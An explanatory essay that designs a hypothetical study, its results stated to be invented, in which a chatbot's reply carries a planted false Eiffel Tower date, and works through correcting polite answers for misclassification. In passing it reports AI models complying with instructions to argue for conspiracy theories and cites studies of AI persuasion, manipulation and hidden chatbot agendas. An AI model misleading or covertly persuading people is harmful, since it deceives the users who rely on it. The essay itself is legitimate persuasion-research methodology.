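A researcher who knows how often people give polite or embarrassed answers can correct for them. The hypothetical study below shows how, and all its results are invented.

### The design

As in the planted-error study, judges plan a trip to Paris with a chatbot, this time for ten minutes, and software adds the wrong opening date for the Eiffel Tower (1899) to one of its replies. Instructing the chatbot to give the wrong date would be less reliable, because some models refuse to mislead people. When Costello and colleagues instructed four systems to argue for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21%.

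Half of the judges take part in a chat. The others are overhearers, who each read one participant's chat, ending with the message that gives the false date. The transcript stops there so that the participant's "oh, okay" can't influence them. Each judge then clicks yes or no to the question "Did the Eiffel Tower open in 1899?", which either comes from the chatbot or appears on a private form. The two roles and two ways of asking make four groups of 400 judges each.

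A week later, a seemingly unrelated survey offers everyone a choice of two tickets. One pays £2 if the tower opened in 1899, and the other pays £2 if it opened in any other year. Judges who believe the chatbot should take the first ticket and miss out on the £2 they would have won with the second. Judges who agreed with the chatbot only to be polite no longer have that reason to agree, because the chatbot isn't part of the survey. Judges who dislike risk have no reason to misreport their beliefs, since the ticket they think is more likely to win is also the safer one.

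A ticket that depends directly on the claim measures belief better than a donation does, because people can accept an argument and still want to keep their money. In the public policy experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, talking with Gemini 3 Pro made people more likely to say they would sign a petition, but did not significantly change how many offered part of their bonus to a related non-profit.

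### What different results would mean

The table gives four possible outcomes. The middle columns show the share of judges who answer yes.

| Likeliest explanation | Participants, chatbot asks | Participants, form asks | Overhearers, chatbot asks | Overhearers, form asks | Take the 1899 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants are polite to the chatbot | 51% | 39% | 42% | 39% | 40% in both roles |
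| Judges are polite to the researchers | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% | 40% in both roles |
| Participants believe the chatbot more than overhearers do | 51% | 51% | 39% | 39% | 54% of participants, 40% of overhearers |
| A question from the chatbot invites a yes | 51% | 39% | 51% | 39% | 40% in both roles |

In the first outcome, participants agree 12 points more often when answering the chatbot than when answering the form, but overhearers agree only 3 points more often. This suggests that having talked with the chatbot makes people reluctant to contradict it. With 400 judges per group, the 12-point gap is easy to detect, but the 9-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 4.9 points and could be due to chance. The researchers would need about 940 judges per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

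The second outcome could also occur if some judges believed the date and then forgot it or looked it up during the week. Offering the tickets to some judges straight after the chat would help separate forgetting from politeness. In the fourth outcome, judges may have thought the chatbot was checking whether they remembered what it had said.

A belief can also strengthen during a delay. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on 53 people's moral judgements was larger two weeks after the conversation than right after it. A belief about a date is less likely than a moral view to strengthen this way, but the tickets show what judges believe a week later, which may differ from what they believed when the chat ended.

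### Working back from answers to belief

Let *b* be the share of judges who believe the claim and *r* the share recorded as believing it. The false-concession rate, *f*, is the share of non-believers who answer yes. The false-denial rate, *m*, is the share of believers who answer no, perhaps because the question sounds like a trick and they don't want to look gullible. Then

r = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

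Suppose that 40% of participants believe the chatbot, and that *f* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.1 when the chatbot itself asks the question. Out of every 100 participants, 36 believers and 15 non-believers answer yes, so *r* is 0.51. If a private form cuts *f* to 0.05, only 3 non-believers answer yes and *r* falls to 0.39. A researcher who used the form for only one of two chatbots could easily conclude that that chatbot was less convincing, even if equally many people believed both.

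The recorded share is too high when the true share of people who believe the claim, *b*, is below f/(f + m), and too low when *b* is above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an equivalent rule for language models that mark other models' answers. In the example, the true share is 0.40. The threshold is 0.71 when the chatbot asks, so the recorded 0.51 is too high, and 0.33 when the form asks, so the recorded 0.39 is slightly too low.

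Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of belief:

b = (r − f)/(1 − m − f)

With the chatbot's figures, this is (0.51 − 0.25)/0.65 = 0.40.

This has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen correction for medical tests, introduced in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). A false concession corresponds to a healthy person who tests positive, and a false denial to an ill person who tests negative. Applying the correction to polite answers is an extrapolation, but the algebra doesn't depend on why the errors happen.

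The correction doesn't work if believers and non-believers are equally likely to say yes, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it is also unreliable close to that point. If *f* were 0.45 and *m* 0.35, the denominator would be 0.2, and any error in *r* would be multiplied by five in the estimate of *b*.

### Measuring false concessions and false denials

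To estimate *f*, the researchers add 100 informed judges to each group. Before the session, they privately tell these judges that the chatbot will give the wrong date and that the tower opened in 1889. The chatbot treats informed judges like everyone else. If 25 of the 100 still answer yes when the chatbot asks, the estimate of *f* is 0.25. That figure includes people who clicked the wrong button. The correction should account for these mistakes because other non-believers will make them too.

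False denials are harder to measure because nobody can instruct a person to believe something. The tickets provide a rough check. If 160 participants take the 1899 ticket and 16 of them had answered no a week earlier, that suggests an *m* of 0.1. But some of the 16 may have changed their minds since, and some false deniers may take the other ticket to stay consistent.

Reporting a range is safer. With *r* at 0.51 and *f* at 0.25, the estimate of *b* is 35% if no believers make a false denial and 47% if a fifth of them do. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend trying a range of plausible values when there are no data on the error rates. They also point out that some values are impossible. For example, if only 20% of judges answered yes and *f* were 0.25, the estimate of *b* would be negative. Chance could produce a negative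 estimate in a small sample, but so could informed judges conceding more often than other non-believers.

### How the uncertainty grows

With 400 judges, a recorded share of 0.51 has a standard error of √(0.51 × 0.49/400), or 0.025. The correction divides this by 0.65, which raises it to 0.038 even if the researchers know *f* and *m* exactly. In practice they have to estimate both error rates, which adds uncertainty. If they estimate each one from 100 people, the standard error is about 0.058.

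The 95% confidence interval for belief is then roughly 29% to 51%. The uncorrected answers have a much narrower interval, 46% to 56%, which excludes the true value of 40%.

The size of the group used to estimate *f* matters most here. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. In the Paris study, the best ratio under the variance formula is about two informed judges for every known believer, which is convenient because known believers are hard to find.

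Borrowing error rates from an earlier study would save money but add uncertainty. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) reanalyses an early survey of infections in a Californian county. The survey's interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. The reanalysis widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly because it allowed for differences in test accuracy between laboratories. People's willingness to contradict a chatbot probably varies between studies at least as much as the accuracy of a blood test does.

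Each of the four groups also needs its own informed judges, because the groups may differ in *f* and a single overall figure could be wrong for some of them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes an automatic scorer that checked whether language models had made unsupported claims after different prompts. The scorer looked accurate overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. In one comparison, it measured a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while a separate language model that rated the same answers measured 2.3.

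Crayton also tried to correct another comparison, using 48 answers per prompt to estimate the error rates. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to be useful. The yes and no buttons in the Paris study avoid this kind of scoring error, but the study still needs enough informed judges.

### Assumptions that could fail

The correction assumes that informed judges behave like people who doubt the date on their own. Informed judges may concede less often, because the researchers have told them that the chatbot is wrong. Suppose they concede 25% of the time, while people who only vaguely remember the date 1889 concede 35% of the time. The recorded share would then be 0.57, and the estimate of belief would be 49% instead of 40%.

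Informed judges may also concede more often than other non-believers. Participants in the leaked-secret experiments hid what they knew, and an informed judge might likewise say yes to avoid spoiling the study. Other informed judges may believe the chatbot despite the warning. People given the live warnings that Smith and colleagues tested still moved an average of 3.3 points towards the AI's goal. If a tenth of the informed judges believed 1899, *f* would appear to be about 0.32 and the estimate of belief would fall to 33%.

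The researchers could teach half of the informed judges the correct date in an ordinary quiz some days earlier, without mentioning the chatbot. These judges would resemble people who happen to know the date, but the chatbot might change more of their minds. If both groups of informed judges conceded at about the same rate, the estimate of *f* would be more believable.

Overhearers differ from participants in more than politeness. They may read carelessly because they aren't planning a trip, or notice more because they don't have to reply. So comparing the two roles can't by itself show how polite participants are. Comparing the answers participants gave to the chatbot with those participants gave on the form is better evidence, because all participants had the same kind of conversation.

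Asking about the date may change what judges believe. The question "Did the Eiffel Tower open in 1899?" could make someone doubt a date they had accepted without thinking, or strengthen their memory of it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a similar concern. Its study revealed a chatbot's hidden strategies in stages, so that interviewers could first hear how participants had understood the conversation.

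To check for this, another 400 participants could have the same chat, answer no questions about the date, and choose a ticket a week later. If 40% of them choose the 1899 ticket, compared with 28% of those who answered the question, being asked probably made people more sceptical. With groups of this size, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

The formula also treats belief as yes or no. A judge who thinks 1899 and 1889 are equally likely doesn't fit either category, and two such judges may click different buttons even if neither is being polite or embarrassed. Asking for a probability would help, but the correction would then need a more complicated model of how people's answers differ from their beliefs.

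### Consent and debriefing

The study gives people a false belief and leaves it in place for a week, so the false claim has to be harmless. The study could use a wrong opening date for the Eiffel Tower, but not a wrong visa rule or medicine dose. Shen and colleagues likewise excluded illegal and extreme topics from their study of hidden incentives.

Judges should agree in advance to take part in research that may mislead them. The US health department published an advisory committee's guidance on which low-risk behavioural studies can skip full ethical review (HHS, 2017). A study that deceives adults can qualify if they agree beforehand to being misled or kept unaware of its purpose. The procedure must also be harmless and take no more than a few hours on a single day, although researchers may collect data for longer. The ten-minute chat fits these conditions, but a review board could reasonably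 object that the false belief lasts a week.

Studies that go through full review can leave more out of the consent form. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, a review board may allow this if the risk is minimal, the omission doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. Researchers should also give participants the missing information afterwards whenever possible.

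A warning in the consent form may make judges more suspicious and so lower the share who believe the date, but it need not ruin the study. Costello and colleagues warned participants that information in the study might be inaccurate, and in their first experiment belief in a conspiracy theory still rose by 13.6 points after an AI argued for it. Participants in a live experiment on a public website would get no such warning. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) cites a news report that researchers secretly ran an unauthorised AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users.

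In the debriefing, the researchers should give the correct date, explain that they planted the false one, and admit that the "unrelated" survey was part of the same study. They should also debrief judges who never came back for the tickets, since those judges would otherwise keep the false belief. Everyone should receive the £2 whichever ticket they chose, because it would be unfair to withhold the money from people for believing the date the researchers planted.

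Corrections can work well. In the same experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a disclosure and then talked with a second AI that rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz. For one wrong date, a short explanation and a quiz question should be enough.

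The debriefing can do harm if it makes people feel foolish. HHS guidance gives the example of a simulated dating app on which every student gets rejected. It concludes that such a study should not skip full review, partly because learning the truth afterwards could humiliate people. Judges in the Paris study should therefore hear that many people accept the date as true, and that the study wasn't testing their intelligence.

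A claim about an invented place would not leave people with a false belief about the real world. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) did not debrief participants whom an AI had tried to persuade about flood risks, because they knew the city was fictional. But a judge can't remember the correct date for a tower that doesn't exist, so a fictional claim would be useless for studying people who notice an error and let it pass.

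### A smaller version

The full study needs 2,400 judges, including the informed judges and the extra group who answer no questions about the date. If there is money for about 250, the best option is to use only participants, give them all the private form, and make 50 of them informed judges.

Reducing false concessions is a better use of a small budget than correcting for them. If *m* is 0.1 and the researchers treat it as known, the form estimates belief with a standard error of about 4.6 points. Letting the chatbot ask would raise the standard error to 7.8 points with the same number of people.

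Judges in the smaller version choose a ticket immediately after filling in the form, and the researchers debrief them before they leave. This version is cheaper and nobody goes home with the wrong date, but judges who have just answered yes may choose the 1899 ticket to stay consistent with their answer.

This version estimates how many people believe the chatbot, but it can't show whether they are polite to it. To test for politeness, the researchers could drop the informed judges and the tickets and have the chatbot ask half of the participants. They would need about 270 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 51% and 39%.
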